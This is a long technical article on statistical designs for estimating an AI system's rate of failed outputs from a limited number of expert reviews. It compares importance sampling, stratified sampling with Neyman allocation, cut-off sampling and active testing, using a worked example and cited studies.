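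The two rules converge as each output's estimated probability of failure approaches 0 or 1, because 0 and 1 are their own square roots. Marchant and Rubinstein use the proportional rule for labels that never change on a second review, but their proof that it becomes optimal requires a model whose predictions converge on the true labels. Until then, the best rule depends on how much the team knows about each label, even if the label itself is fixed. In Kim and colleagues' tests, each outcome is a majority vote over several runs of a language model. With many votes, most prompts probably fail almost always or almost never, so the proportional rule should work nearly as well as the square-root rule.

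It can also work well in practice. Marchant and Rubinstein tested a version of it with fixed probabilities on pairs of product listings, where there were 1,075 non-matching pairs for each match. Random sampling's mean squared error was at least ten times that of this version. However, they were estimating F1, which ignores pairs that a classifier correctly leaves unmatched, so this result doesn't apply directly to estimating a failure rate.

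Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared the two rules directly by drawing 80 labels from 899 handwritten digits. They measured each design's *relative efficiency*, which is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design. Relative efficiency was 1.65 when they drew digits in proportion to the classifier's doubt about each one, and 3.44 when they used the square root of the doubt. The dataset is small and has a failure rate of 3.8%, but the difference is in the direction the formula predicts.

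The best proposal also depends on what the team wants to estimate. Suppose the team wants to estimate the rates of dangerous outputs and broken code from the same reviews, and output *i* is dangerous with probability *aᵢ* and contains broken code with probability *bᵢ*. To minimise the sum of the two estimates' variances, the team should draw outputs in proportion to √(*aᵢ* + *bᵢ*). *Optimal Importance Sampling Densities for Estimating Several Expectations at Once* (2026) extends this to other ways of scoring the errors and again finds a square root, in which the weights on the separate quantities depend on the scoring method.

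### When one label outweighs the rest

An unbiased estimator can still be far off in a single sample. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, but the grader's score for one failure is so wrong that the proposal gives it a hundredth of the uniform chance. That failure has a weight of 100, so if it is drawn once in a sample of 500, it adds 100/500, or 20 percentage points, to the estimate, and the team reports a failure rate of about 20%.

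The chance of drawing that output is one in 20,000. In the other 19,999 samples, the failure is missing and the estimate is too low by 0.001 percentage points on average. The rare jump of 20 points exactly offsets this shortfall. If the grader makes the same mistake on 20 failures, the chance of such a jump rises to about one in 1,000. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, call controlling the variance the "biggest challenge" in any use of importance sampling.

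The team can calculate all the weights before any expert starts reading, because they depend only on the proposal. The largest weight divided by the number of draws is the most that one failure can add to the estimate. Under the square-root rule in the example, that is 0.47 percentage points. If it is 20 percentage points, the team should change the design. The labels in an ordinary sample wouldn't reveal this problem, because they don't include the failure with the large weight.

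To limit the weights, reviewers usually draw a share λ of the sample uniformly and the rest from the proposal distribution. Each output then has at least λ times its uniform chance of selection, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. If half the sample is uniform, the maximum weight is 2, and a single failure moves a 500-draw estimate by at most 0.4 percentage points. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the weights use the selection probabilities of the mixture.

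Mixing in uniform draws means that some reviews go to outputs the proposal would have skipped. In the example, making half the draws uniform raises the standard error of the square-root rule from 0.049 to 0.056 percentage points. It lowers the standard error of the proportional rule from 0.141 to 0.060, because the weight on failures the grader cleared drops from 45 to just under 2. Even with a useless grader, a half share of uniform draws keeps the variance to at most about twice that of a uniform sample.

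Kim and colleagues tried uniform shares of 10%, 30% and 50% on school mathematics problems. For each share, they divided the number of model runs uniform sampling needed by the number importance sampling needed to get an equally narrow confidence interval. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem template, where a single input value caused most of the failures, this ratio fell from 156 to 85 and then 83 as the uniform share grew. On another template with less consistent failures, the ratio was 0.96 at a 10% share, meaning importance sampling was slightly worse than uniform sampling, but it rose to 1.23 at 30% and 1.35 at 50%. Increasing the uniform share therefore reduced efficiency most where the proposal was excellent and improved it where the proposal was poor.

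Setting a minimum selection probability works in much the same way. In *Active Testing*, Kossen and colleagues never let an item's chance of selection fall below 0.2 times the uniform chance, which limits the weights to about 5. Marchant and Rubinstein also suggest mixing because a team may later want to use the same labels to estimate something else, and a less specialised sample is more likely to suit that purpose.

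A team that has already drawn its sample can clip the weights by replacing every weight above some limit with the limit itself. This lowers the variance but always biases the estimated failure rate downwards, because failures with large weights now count for too little. If the team in the example uses the proportional rule and clips at 10, the standard error falls from 0.141 to 0.054 percentage points and the average estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.0984%.

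That tradeoff looks excellent, but only because the cleared group contains just two failures. If it contained 50, the bias would be about 0.04 percentage points, and the team couldn't detect this from a sample with ten cleared outputs. Collecting more labels reduces the variance, but the bias stays the same unless the team also raises the limit. Mixing is safer when the team can still change the design.

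**Normalising the weights.** The third remedy is to divide the weighted sum of failures by the sum of the weights in the sample instead of by *n*. The estimate then always lies between 0 and 100%, and the team needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor. The estimate has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

Normalising the weights helps little when failures are rare. If the other weights in the sample add up to about 500, a failure with a weight of 100 adds 100/600, or 17 percentage points, to the estimated failure rate instead of 20. Under the square-root rule in the example, normalising increases the variance by about 2%. It helps more when failures are common, because the estimate no longer moves with the total weight of the sample.

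It also changes the best proposal. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) derives the optimum for ratio estimates. Applied to a failure rate, its formula makes *qᵢ* proportional to √(*pᵢ*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *pᵢ*)*p*²). Even an output that the grader gives a zero probability of failure has a chance of selection proportional to *p*, about 1/280 of a flagged output's chance in the example. The paper also warns against taking a model's own probabilities at face value, especially very high or very low ones, and replaces them with more moderate estimates before setting the chances.

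### Combining strata with importance sampling

Another way to steady the weights is *stratified importance sampling*, an established technique in simulation and financial risk that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, both at Amazon, adapted to the monitoring of classifiers in January 2026. The team first splits the pool into strata, such as the categories a classifier predicted or the versions of a product. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size. Within a stratum, the team draws outputs with unequal chances based on a score and weights the labels back to that stratum. It then averages the strata according to their shares of the pool:

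estimate = Σ *sⱼ* × [(1/*nⱼ*) × Σ *yᵢ*/(*Nⱼ* × *qᵢⱼ*)]

Stratum *j* contains *Nⱼ* outputs, makes up a share *sⱼ* of the pool, and gets *nⱼ* reviews. A draw within the stratum selects output *i* with probability *qᵢⱼ*.

Fixed quotas remove the random variation in how many draws land in each stratum, and stratifying can also prevent large weights. A low-scoring output gets a large weight if the team compares it with the whole pool, but a weight near 1 if every other output in its stratum also has a low score.

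Two theorems give the conditions under which the method beats its ingredients. The theorem on plain importance sampling compares the share of draws that it would make in each stratum, *rⱼ*, with the stratum's share of the pool, *sⱼ*. If *Tⱼ* is the variance of the weighted labels within a stratum and *fⱼ* is its failure rate, the combined method is at least as good when

Σ (*rⱼ* − *sⱼ*) × *Tⱼ* + variance of *fⱼ* across the draws ≥ 0

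The proof contains a mistake. It assumes that the average weighted label within stratum *j* is *fⱼ*, but under plain importance sampling the average is *sⱼfⱼ*/*rⱼ*. These are equal only if the proposal already gives the stratum its share of the pool. The correct condition is

Σ *rⱼ*(1 − *rⱼ*/*sⱼ*) × *Tⱼ* + variance of *sⱼfⱼ*/*rⱼ* across the draws ≥ 0

In the example, suppose the grader's three groups are the strata and the team uses the square-root rule. The combined method then has 7.7 times the variance of plain importance sampling, because quotas in proportion to size send only five reviews to the flagged group, where the square-root rule alone would have sent 127. The printed condition wrongly suggests that the combined method is better if each *Tⱼ* is worked out as a variance.

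The other theorem compares the combined method with ordinary stratified sampling, which draws uniformly within each stratum. The combined method is more precise if its unequal selection chances reduce the variance within strata on average, weighted by stratum size. The proposal can therefore work poorly in some strata if it works well in others. This result holds as long as the weights are calculated within each stratum. A team can't check either theorem's condition before the review because both depend on the labels.

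Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets, repeating each simulated review 250 to 1,000 times. The table shows relative efficiency, where 1 means no better than random sampling.

| Dataset and failure rate | Reviews | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial records, 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial records, 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
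| MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Digits (a smaller set), 3.78% | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs), 18.83% | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Credit default, 18.88% | 600 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 0.87 |

The combined method usually did best, and its gains over random sampling were largest where failures were rarest. It did worse than plain importance sampling on Digits with 80 reviews, on CIFAR-10 with 750 and on the industrial records with 2,500, although the last two gaps are smaller than the standard errors. On credit default, it did worse than random sampling with 300 reviews (0.93) and 600 reviews (0.87), but it did well with 500. Its performance shouldn't change that much between 500 and 600 reviews, so differences of this size are probably simulation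 noise.

Some of the appendix figures are also inconsistent. For one Digits test with 80 reviews, the two importance-sampling methods have the same mean squared error but relative efficiencies of 1.65 and 1.13. Small differences between the methods are therefore weak evidence, but a sixfold gain over random sampling on the industrial records is too large to dismiss.

The industrial records also provide a test of the square-root rule. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro set each record's chance of selection in proportion to a score raised to a power of either 0.25 or 0.5. A power of 0.5 is the square-root rule if the score is proportional to the chance of failure. With 500 reviews, moving from 0.25 to 0.5 raised the efficiency of plain importance sampling from 2.79 to 4.18, but the uncertainty in its measured error grew from about 5% to 25%, possibly because a few heavily weighted failures dominated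 some of the simulated reviews. For the combined method, efficiency rose from 4.72 to 6.32 and the uncertainty stayed at about 5%. Stratifying seems to have kept most of the benefit of the higher power while avoiding the largest swings in the estimate.

None of the datasets has a failure rate as low as 0.1%, and a team that reviews only once can't try several strata and scores and keep the best. In the example, the team should avoid using the grader's groups as strata with quotas proportional to their size. It could instead stratify by topic and use the grader's score to set each output's chance of being reviewed within its topic, or keep the grader's groups and give the flagged group far more reviews than a proportional quota would.

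## How should a fixed number of reviews be divided among groups of outputs?

In ordinary *stratified sampling*, the team sets a quota of reviews for each stratum and draws outputs uniformly within it. Here the strata are the grader's three groups. In the example, the same 500 reviews can give a standard error of 0.137 or 0.049 percentage points, depending on how the team divides them among the groups.

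### The estimate and its variance

As before, stratum *j* contains *Nⱼ* outputs, makes up a share *sⱼ* of the pool, has a failure rate of *fⱼ* and gets *nⱼ* reviews. If reviewers find *kⱼ* failures in it, the estimate averages the strata's failure rates by their shares of the pool:

estimate = Σ *sⱼ* × *kⱼ*/*nⱼ*

Suppose the team reviews 124 flagged, 183 doubtful and 193 cleared outputs, and finds ten failures, all in the flagged group. The failure rate in that group is 10/124, or 8.1%. Flagged outputs are 1% of the pool, so the estimated failure rate for the whole pool is 0.081%. Doubtful outputs are 9% of the pool, so one failure among those reviewed would add 0.09 × 1/183, or 0.049 percentage points, to the estimate.

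Every output in a stratum has the same inclusion probability, *nⱼ*/*Nⱼ*, so this estimator is equivalent to the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is unbiased for any strata and quotas, as long as each stratum gets at least one review.

The draws in different strata are independent, so their variances add up:

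variance = Σ *sⱼ*² × (*σⱼ*²/*nⱼ*) × (1 − *nⱼ*/*Nⱼ*)

Here *σⱼ* is the standard deviation of the labels within the stratum. For yes-or-no labels, *σⱼ*² is almost exactly *fⱼ*(1 − *fⱼ*). The last factor is the *finite-population correction*, which reaches zero when reviewers have read the whole stratum. It is close to 1 for small quotas, and the figures below omit it except where the team reviews only flagged outputs.

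### Quotas in proportion to size

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum the same share of the reviews as it has of the pool, so *nⱼ* = *n* × *sⱼ*. In the example, that means 5 flagged, 45 doubtful and 450 cleared outputs. To see what this gains, split the variance of a uniform random sample into two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = (1/*n*) × [Σ *sⱼσⱼ*² + Σ *sⱼ*(*fⱼ* − *p*)²]

The first sum is the variation within strata, and the second is the variation between them. Proportional quotas remove the second sum because they fix the number of flagged outputs in the sample. But in the example the second sum is only 6% of the total, so the standard error falls only from 0.141 to 0.137 percentage points. The second sum is small because even among flagged outputs, 92% are acceptable.

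Stratification doesn't improve the estimate if all strata have the same failure rate. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) shows that in this case, proportional stratification gives a slightly worse estimate than a simple random sample does when reviewers never draw the same output twice. The loss is negligible when each stratum has thousands of outputs.

### Neyman allocation

The best quotas follow from asking what one more review would achieve. Raising a stratum's quota from *nⱼ* to *nⱼ* + 1 lowers the variance by an amount proportional to

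*Nⱼ*²*σⱼ*²/(*nⱼ*(*nⱼ* + 1))

If this is larger in one stratum than in another, the team should move a review to the first. When no move helps, the reductions are about equal, which means that *Nⱼσⱼ*/*nⱼ* is the same everywhere. The quotas are then

*nⱼ* = *n* × *Nⱼσⱼ*/Σ *Nᵢσᵢ*

where the sum runs over all the strata. This is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Each stratum gets reviews in proportion to its size times its standard deviation.

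The formula rarely gives whole numbers. *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms* (Wright, 2016) gives an algorithm that starts with one review per stratum and adds the rest one at a time, each to the stratum where it lowers the variance most. Rounding the formula's results doesn't always give the best whole-number allocation, but with 500 reviews and three strata the difference has no practical effect.

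| | Flagged | Doubtful | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
| Failure rate | 8% | 0.2% | 0.0022% |
| Standard deviation | 0.271 | 0.0447 | 0.00471 |
| Size × standard deviation | 271 | 402 | 424 |
| Reviews | 124 | 183 | 193 |
| Chance of review | 1 in 8 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 466 |

These quotas give a standard error of about 0.049 percentage points and a variance 7.8 times lower than proportional quotas do. They are almost the same as the expected draws under the square-root rule (127, 181 and 191), because √(*f*(1 − *f*)) is nearly √*f* when *f* is small.

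The cleared stratum still gets the most reviews, even though it has only two failures. Its failure rate is 3,600 times lower than the flagged rate, but its standard deviation is only 58 times smaller because standard deviation depends on the square root of the rate. The cleared stratum is also 90 times larger, which outweighs its smaller standard deviation. As under the square-root rule, a single failure found among the cleared reviews would raise the estimate by 0.47 percentage points, and more cleared reviews would reduce that increase.

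The estimate jumps only if reviewers find at least one of the two cleared failures. This has a 0.4% chance of happening but accounts for 39% of the variance. In the other 99.6% of samples, the estimate averages 0.098%, with a standard error of 0.038 percentage points.

With a large budget, the formula can assign more reviews to a stratum than it has outputs. Of 5,000 reviews, it would assign 1,236 to the 1,000 flagged outputs. The usual fix, described in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026), is to review the whole stratum and use the formula again to divide the remaining reviews among the other strata. Here the team would review all 1,000 flagged outputs, plus 1,946 doubtful ones and 2,054 cleared ones.

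### When flagged outputs cost more to review

Flagged outputs may take longer to review than the rest. If one review in stratum *j* costs *cⱼ*, the team should compare how much each stratum lowers the variance per unit of money. At the best quotas, *Nⱼ*²*σⱼ*²/(*cⱼnⱼ*²) is the same everywhere, so

*nⱼ* is proportional to *Nⱼσⱼ*/√*cⱼ*

*Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata* describes this as the standard method in survey work. If reviews in one stratum cost four times as much, that stratum gets half as many reviews relative to the other strata as it otherwise would.

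Suppose reviewing a flagged output uses four units of the budget, reviewing any other output uses one, and the team has 500 units. If the team ignores this difference and keeps the Neyman proportions, it can complete only 287 reviews.

| Quotas | Flagged / doubtful / cleared | Total reviews | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, ignoring cost | 71 / 105 / 111 | 287 | 0.065 |
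| Adjusted for cost | 50 / 147 / 155 | 352 | 0.061 |

The adjustment lowers the variance by 11%, a useful gain but small compared with the gain from abandoning proportional quotas. Even after the adjustment, the 50 flagged reviews use about 40% of the money.

### Reviewing only the flagged outputs

A team might reasonably ask why it should spend 376 reviews on outputs where it expects to find less than half a failure. Suppose it reviews 500 of the 1,000 flagged outputs instead and counts every other output as acceptable. This is the design that misses 20 failures, so its bias is −0.02 percentage points. Its standard error is only 0.0086 percentage points, since reviewers read half the stratum. The root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) is

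√(0.020² + 0.0086²) ≈ 0.022 percentage points

That is less than half the 0.049 under Neyman allocation, so the biased design is much better if the grader is as good as the example assumes.

Survey statisticians call this *cut-off sampling*. Elisson and Elvers (2001), in *Cut-off Sampling and Estimation*, describe its use in business surveys, which often leave out firms below a certain size and spare them the paperwork. Statisticians then have to make assumptions about the missing firms. Benedetti, Bee and Espa (2010) note that it can be a good choice when the reduction in variance more than makes up for a small bias. But a statistical office usually has some idea of how much small firms contribute, while the review team knows how many outputs the grader cleared but not how many of them are failures.

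The next table shows what happens if the grader missed more failures than the team thinks. The flagged and doubtful groups stay the same, as do the Neyman quotas of 124, 183 and 193. Errors are in percentage points.

| Failures among the cleared | True failure rate | Root MSE, flagged only | Root MSE, Neyman quotas | Chance that 193 cleared reviews find one or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100% | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.4% |
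| 50 | 0.148% | 0.069 | 0.157 | 10% |
| 430 | 0.528% | 0.448 | 0.448 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.098% | 1.018 | 0.680 | 88% |

Reviewing only flagged outputs has a lower mean squared error than stratified sampling until the cleared stratum contains about 430 failures. But a team that reviewed only flagged outputs could not tell whether it was below that number, because its 500 labels would be the same in every row. It would report a rate of about 0.08%, with the same narrow interval, even when the true rate was more than 13 times higher. In the bottom row, a stratified sample would very probably include a cleared failure, from which the team could learn that the grader had missed many more.

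Even in the top row, a nominal 95% interval around the flagged-only estimate would contain the true rate only a little over a third of the time, because it accounts for sampling error but not for the bias.

A less extreme version leaves out only the cleared outputs and divides the 500 reviews between the other two groups, about 201 flagged and 299 doubtful. The root mean squared error is then 0.029 percentage points, and the bias comes from missing two failures instead of 20. The estimate still relies on the grader being right about 90,000 outputs that nobody has read.

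A team that reviews only flagged outputs should report the number of failures among the flagged outputs, because that is what it measured. About 80 is a sound estimate of that number and a rough minimum for the whole pool.

### Setting quotas without knowing the failure rates

Like the square-root rule, Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the team doesn't yet know, but the quotas can be fairly wrong without adding much error. If the team's estimate of the failure rate in the cleared stratum is four times too high, it will give that stratum 279 reviews instead of 193, and the standard error will rise from 0.049 to 0.052 percentage points. An estimate four times too low raises the standard error by the same amount.

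Equal quotas need no guess. In the example, about 167 reviews per stratum give a standard error of 0.050 percentage points, almost as good as the optimum. This is partly luck, because the three strata happen to have similar products of size and standard deviation. But even when these products differ, equal quotas limit how much the variance can exceed the optimum. *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) shows that splitting an experiment equally between treatment and control at most doubles the variance compared with the best split. By the same algebra, equal quotas across three strata at most triple it. Proportional quotas have no such limit, as the 7.8-fold loss in the example shows.

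Estimating the standard deviations from a pilot instead is unreliable when failures are rare, because the pilot will usually contain none from the cleared stratum. Fifty reviews of cleared outputs would turn up no failures 99.9% of the time, so the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the formula would give the stratum no further reviews. Yamin warns of this problem, and Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, find that quotas from a small pilot can do worse than an equal split. Methods that adjust the quotas as labels arrive are meant to avoid the problem.

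A simple safeguard is to set a minimum number of reviews for every stratum. For example, a team convinced that the cleared stratum contains no failures would still review the minimum number of outputs from it, and would divide the other reviews between flagged and doubtful outputs in the Neyman proportions.

| Minimum for the cleared stratum | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 |
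| 50 | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.054 |
| 193 (the optimum) | 0.049 |

With a minimum of 100 reviews per stratum, the team loses little precision even though its belief was wrong. Wright points out that an unbiased variance estimate requires at least two reviews per stratum, but two is far too few here. If both reviewed outputs are acceptable, the estimated variance is zero, whether the stratum contains two failures or 2,000.

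Minimum quotas also matter when a small group is important in its own right. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) caution in *TS-Neyman* that quotas chosen to estimate one overall average may assign few labels to groups that matter for safety or fairness. They recommend setting minimums, deciding beforehand which groups to report separately, and publishing how many labels each group received.

Another option is to estimate the standard deviations from a cheaper model. Liu and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers. A small model answered each question ten times, and they grouped the questions by how much the meaning of its answers varied. The share of answers that agreed with the most common one, averaged over each stratum, gave a value *a*, and they set the quotas in proportion to

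*Nⱼ* × (√(*aⱼ*(1 − *aⱼ*)) + 0.75)

The added 0.75 keeps the quota from falling close to zero in groups where the small model nearly always agrees with itself. The comparison between this allocation and a uniform sample used 3,000 academic questions and measured mean squared error, averaged over budgets of 50 to 800 labels.

| Quotas | MSE as a share of uniform sampling |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
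| Proportional | 91.4% |
| From the small model | 83.7% |
| Neyman, with the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

The small model's quotas seem to achieve most of the available gain, although the simulations were noisy. With 100 labels, its quotas had an MSE of 80.7%, lower than the 85.7% for the true Neyman quotas, even though the Neyman quotas should be the best possible.

Adding 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation would be a poor choice for rare failures. A yes-or-no label can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so this formula never samples one stratum at more than 1.7 times the rate of another. The best design in the example samples flagged outputs at 58 times the rate of cleared ones. Even if the team knew the true standard deviations, adding 0.75 to each would give quotas of about 7, 47 and 446 and a standard error of 0.122 percentage points. A minimum number of reviews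 protects the cleared stratum with a much smaller loss of precision.

More generally, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that quotas based on automatic scores help only where the scores' uncertainty matches the actual variation in human judgements, and can do harm where it doesn't.

### Choosing the strata

The team can form strata from anything it knows about every output before the review, such as the grader's score, the topic, the language or the type of attack in the prompt. It can't use the expert labels, and it should fix the boundaries before the first label comes in.

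When failures are rare, stratifying improves precision much only if the strata have very different failure rates. Suppose half the outputs are in one language and half in another, and the first half contains 75 of the 100 failures. The first half's failure rate is three times the second's, but even with the best quotas the standard error is 0.137 percentage points, hardly better than with a uniform sample. By contrast, the failure rates of the grader's flagged and cleared groups differ by a factor of 3,600.

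Language, topic and attack type are still worth using for other reasons. For example, the team may want a separate failure rate for each language, or may suspect that the grader is unreliable in one of them. If so, the outputs that the grader cleared in the suspect language could form their own stratum with a high minimum number of reviews, since that is where the grader is most likely to have missed failures.

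The number of strata also matters. If the team merged the doubtful and cleared outputs into one stratum, the lowest achievable standard error would rise from 0.049 to 0.075 percentage points, because most of that stratum's reviews would go to outputs that almost never fail. But adding strata leaves fewer reviews for each. Crossing the three groups with ten topics makes 30 strata, with fewer than 17 reviews each on average. The 124 flagged reviews would come to about 12 per topic, which would find one failure per topic on average.

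Liu and colleagues tried between two and eight strata and did best with five. Using only two strata mixed easy and hard questions, while using eight left some strata with too few labels.

### Evidence from essays and search results

Mozer and colleagues studied how to choose which essays people should mark when a language model has already scored them all. Their estimate starts from the model's average score and uses the human marks to correct it, so each stratum should contain essays on which the model makes similar errors. Using two collections in which people had marked every essay, they simulated marking only 30%.

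The first collection came from a trial of a reading programme and contained 5,294 essays by young pupils. ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.61 with the human marks and were too high, especially for the essays it scored highest. Dividing the essays in each arm of the trial into four groups by ChatGPT's score, with proportional quotas, reduced the variance by about 22% compared with random selection. The second collection had 25,996 essays by older pupils. ChatGPT overrated short essays most, so the best grouping used both its score and the essay's length. This reduced the variance by about 21%.

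Neyman quotas lowered the variance by only another 3 or 4% in one sample from each collection, even when calculated from the true standard deviations, which a real team wouldn't have. Mozer and colleagues therefore recommend proportional quotas for most purposes.

That advice doesn't apply to rare failures. In their strata, the standard deviation of the model's errors varied by a factor of 1.6 at most, so there was little reason to review one stratum at a higher rate than another. Kim found the same pattern in calculations for two groups of outputs that an automatic judge rates with different accuracy. Reviewing the groups at different rates saved up to 12.9% of the human reviews when the judge's ratings explained 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other. When the judge's ratings explained 60% and 30%, it saved barely 2%. In the example, the standard deviations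 differ by a factor of 58, and how many reviews each stratum gets matters far more than stratifying itself.

Proportional quotas can work very well if the strata separate correct outputs from incorrect ones more cleanly. Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues checked language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search query (*Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*). They counted how many human labels they needed to estimate a model's average error to within 0.05, using three models and three collections of queries.

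The best single basis for strata was the model's label, because the models made more mistakes with some labels than others. The model's stated probability for its label was much less informative. Stratifying by label alone reduced the number of human labels needed by 12% to 76%, depending on the model and the collection. Using both the label and the probability reduced it by as much as 86% in one case, from an average of 824 to 115.

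The largest savings may be somewhat overstated. The procedure stops as soon as the calculated interval is narrow enough, which can happen early if the labels sampled from a small stratum happen not to vary. Merlo and colleagues reported average estimates from only ten runs per setting, but not how often the intervals contained the true value. The models also made errors often, so a few hundred labels included many of them.

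Adding strata didn't always reduce the number of labels needed. For one model and collection, the number fell to 818 with five strata but was 879 with seven. The benefit also depended on the quantity being estimated. For Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, stratifying one collection increased the number of labels needed. One model needed 3,025 labels with two strata, compared with 1,298 in a simple random sample. More than 85% of the items in that collection fell into a single stratum, and the kappa estimator needs a substantial number of labels from every stratum, including the small ones. A team that wants to report both the failure rate and the grader's agreement with experts should therefore check its quotas against both before the review starts.

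## Should the next output reviewed depend on the labels already collected?

In every design so far, the team sets each output's chance of review before an expert reads anything. It could instead revise those chances as labels come in, and review more of the kinds of output that are failing. When failures are rare, the labels provide little information for doing this. Under the square-root rule, 500 reviews find about ten failures, nearly all in outputs the grader had already flagged. Revising the chances can even do harm if the team assumes that a group with no failures so far has none at all.

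### How active testing works

In *Active Testing*, Kossen and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure that relies on a surrogate model to predict how an expert would label each output.

1. Train the surrogate on whatever the team already has, such as old labels or the grader's scores, and use it to give every unread output a probability of failure.
2. Turn these probabilities into chances of selection with an *acquisition rule*, such as the square-root rule.
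3. Draw one output with those chances, and record the chance it had.
4. Ask an expert to label it.
5. Retrain the surrogate with the new label, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The team then averages the labels, using weights that correct for the outputs' unequal chances of being selected. Only step 5 makes the design adaptive; without it, the design is importance sampling with a fixed proposal.

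Kossen and colleagues draw outputs in proportion to their expected loss. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses the square-root form instead, mixes in a small share of uniform draws, and adds a correction based on easily obtained predictions.

The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model under test. When Kossen and colleagues used an image classifier as its own surrogate, active testing did worse than uniform sampling because the classifier assigned high confidence to many of its wrong answers. A random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, did best in that experiment, although it took less compute to train.

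Active testing resembles *active learning*, which picks the training examples that will most improve a model, but the two can call for different labels. Suppose experts reject half of a certain kind of answer for reasons nobody can predict from the text. More labels of that kind would teach a model little, so active learning would select other answers. Someone estimating a failure rate has to keep sampling that kind, because experts could accept or reject each answer, which adds to the variance. Kossen and colleagues found that a popular active-learning rule based only on uncertainty that more labels could remove gave worse estimates than a simple rule based on total uncertainty.

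Bias also matters more in testing than in training, because a test has no other error for the bias to offset. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* found that training a neural network on an unrepresentative selection of examples can help it, because the bias partly offsets the network's tendency to fit its training data too closely.

### Weights when the chances keep changing

The importance-sampling weights given earlier assume fixed chances and allow repeat draws. In active testing the chances change at every step, and the team never draws an output again once it has a label. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* derives weights for this case. Let the pool hold *N* outputs and the budget cover *n* labels, and let *qₘ* be the chance that draw *m* had of selecting the output it selected. That label gets the weight

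*vₘ* = 1 + (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − *m*) × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1) × *qₘ*) − 1]

and the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE) is the average of the weighted labels:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *vₘyₘ*

Just before draw *m*, *N* − *m* + 1 outputs are unread, so the fraction inside the brackets is the uniform chance divided by the chance the team used. A label from a uniform draw gets a weight of 1.

Take a pool of five outputs and a budget of two labels. The output selected first had a chance of 0.5, and the one selected second had a chance of 0.1. Their weights are

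*v₁* = 1 + 3/4 × [1/(5 × 0.5) − 1] = 0.55

*v₂* = 1 + 3/3 × [1/(4 × 0.1) − 1] = 2.5

If only the first output is a failure, the estimate is 0.55/2, or 27.5%. If only the second is, the estimate is 2.5/2, or 125%. A failure rate can't exceed 100%, but a single estimate can, because LURE, like the earlier weighted estimators, is right only on average.

The average is right because each draw gives an unbiased estimate of the whole pool's failure rate, however the earlier labels influenced the chances. Dividing the new label by *N* × *qₘ* gives, on average over the outputs that the draw might have selected, the number of failures among the unread outputs divided by *N*. Adding the number of failures already found, also divided by *N*, gives the estimate for the whole pool.

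In the pool of five, the two draws give the estimates 0.4*y₁* and 0.2*y₁* + 2*y₂*. A plain average would be unbiased, but it would give early labels too much weight. If both draws had been uniform, the first label would get a weight of 1.2 and the second 0.8. LURE removes this imbalance by weighting the two estimates 37.5% and 62.5%.

As with fixed selection chances, a poor surrogate doesn't bias the estimate as long as every unread output has some chance of selection at every step. A team that would otherwise always pick the top-scoring output can meet this condition by making a share of its picks uniformly at random.

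With 500 labels from 100,000 outputs, (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − *m*) never drops below 0.995, so the weights are nearly the same as 1/(*N* × *qₘ*), and the earlier points about large weights apply to LURE too. Adaptation adds another problem because each weight is fixed at the time of the draw. If an untrained surrogate gives a failure a tiny chance of selection and the team draws it, the label keeps its huge weight no matter how good the surrogate later becomes.

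### Letting the surrogate fill in the rest

Kossen and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, the 2022 sequel to *Active Testing*. The labels serve only to train the surrogate, and the estimate is the average of its predictions over the whole pool:

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *p̂ᵢ*

Here *p̂ᵢ* is the surrogate's final probability that output *i* is a failure. The estimate uses no weights, so one odd label can't dominate it. Each retraining revises the predictions for every output. The team can also choose outputs by any rule, including always taking the one that looks most informative.

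The drawback is that the estimate is biased by exactly the average error in the surrogate's probabilities, and when failures are rare, even very small errors matter. Suppose the surrogate gives each cleared output a 0.1% chance of being a failure, when the true share is 0.002%. Few people would notice such an error in a classifier, but over 90,000 outputs it adds 0.088 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, nearly doubling it. If the surrogate instead gives every cleared and doubtful output a probability of zero, the estimate misses 20 failures, just as reviewing only flagged outputs does.

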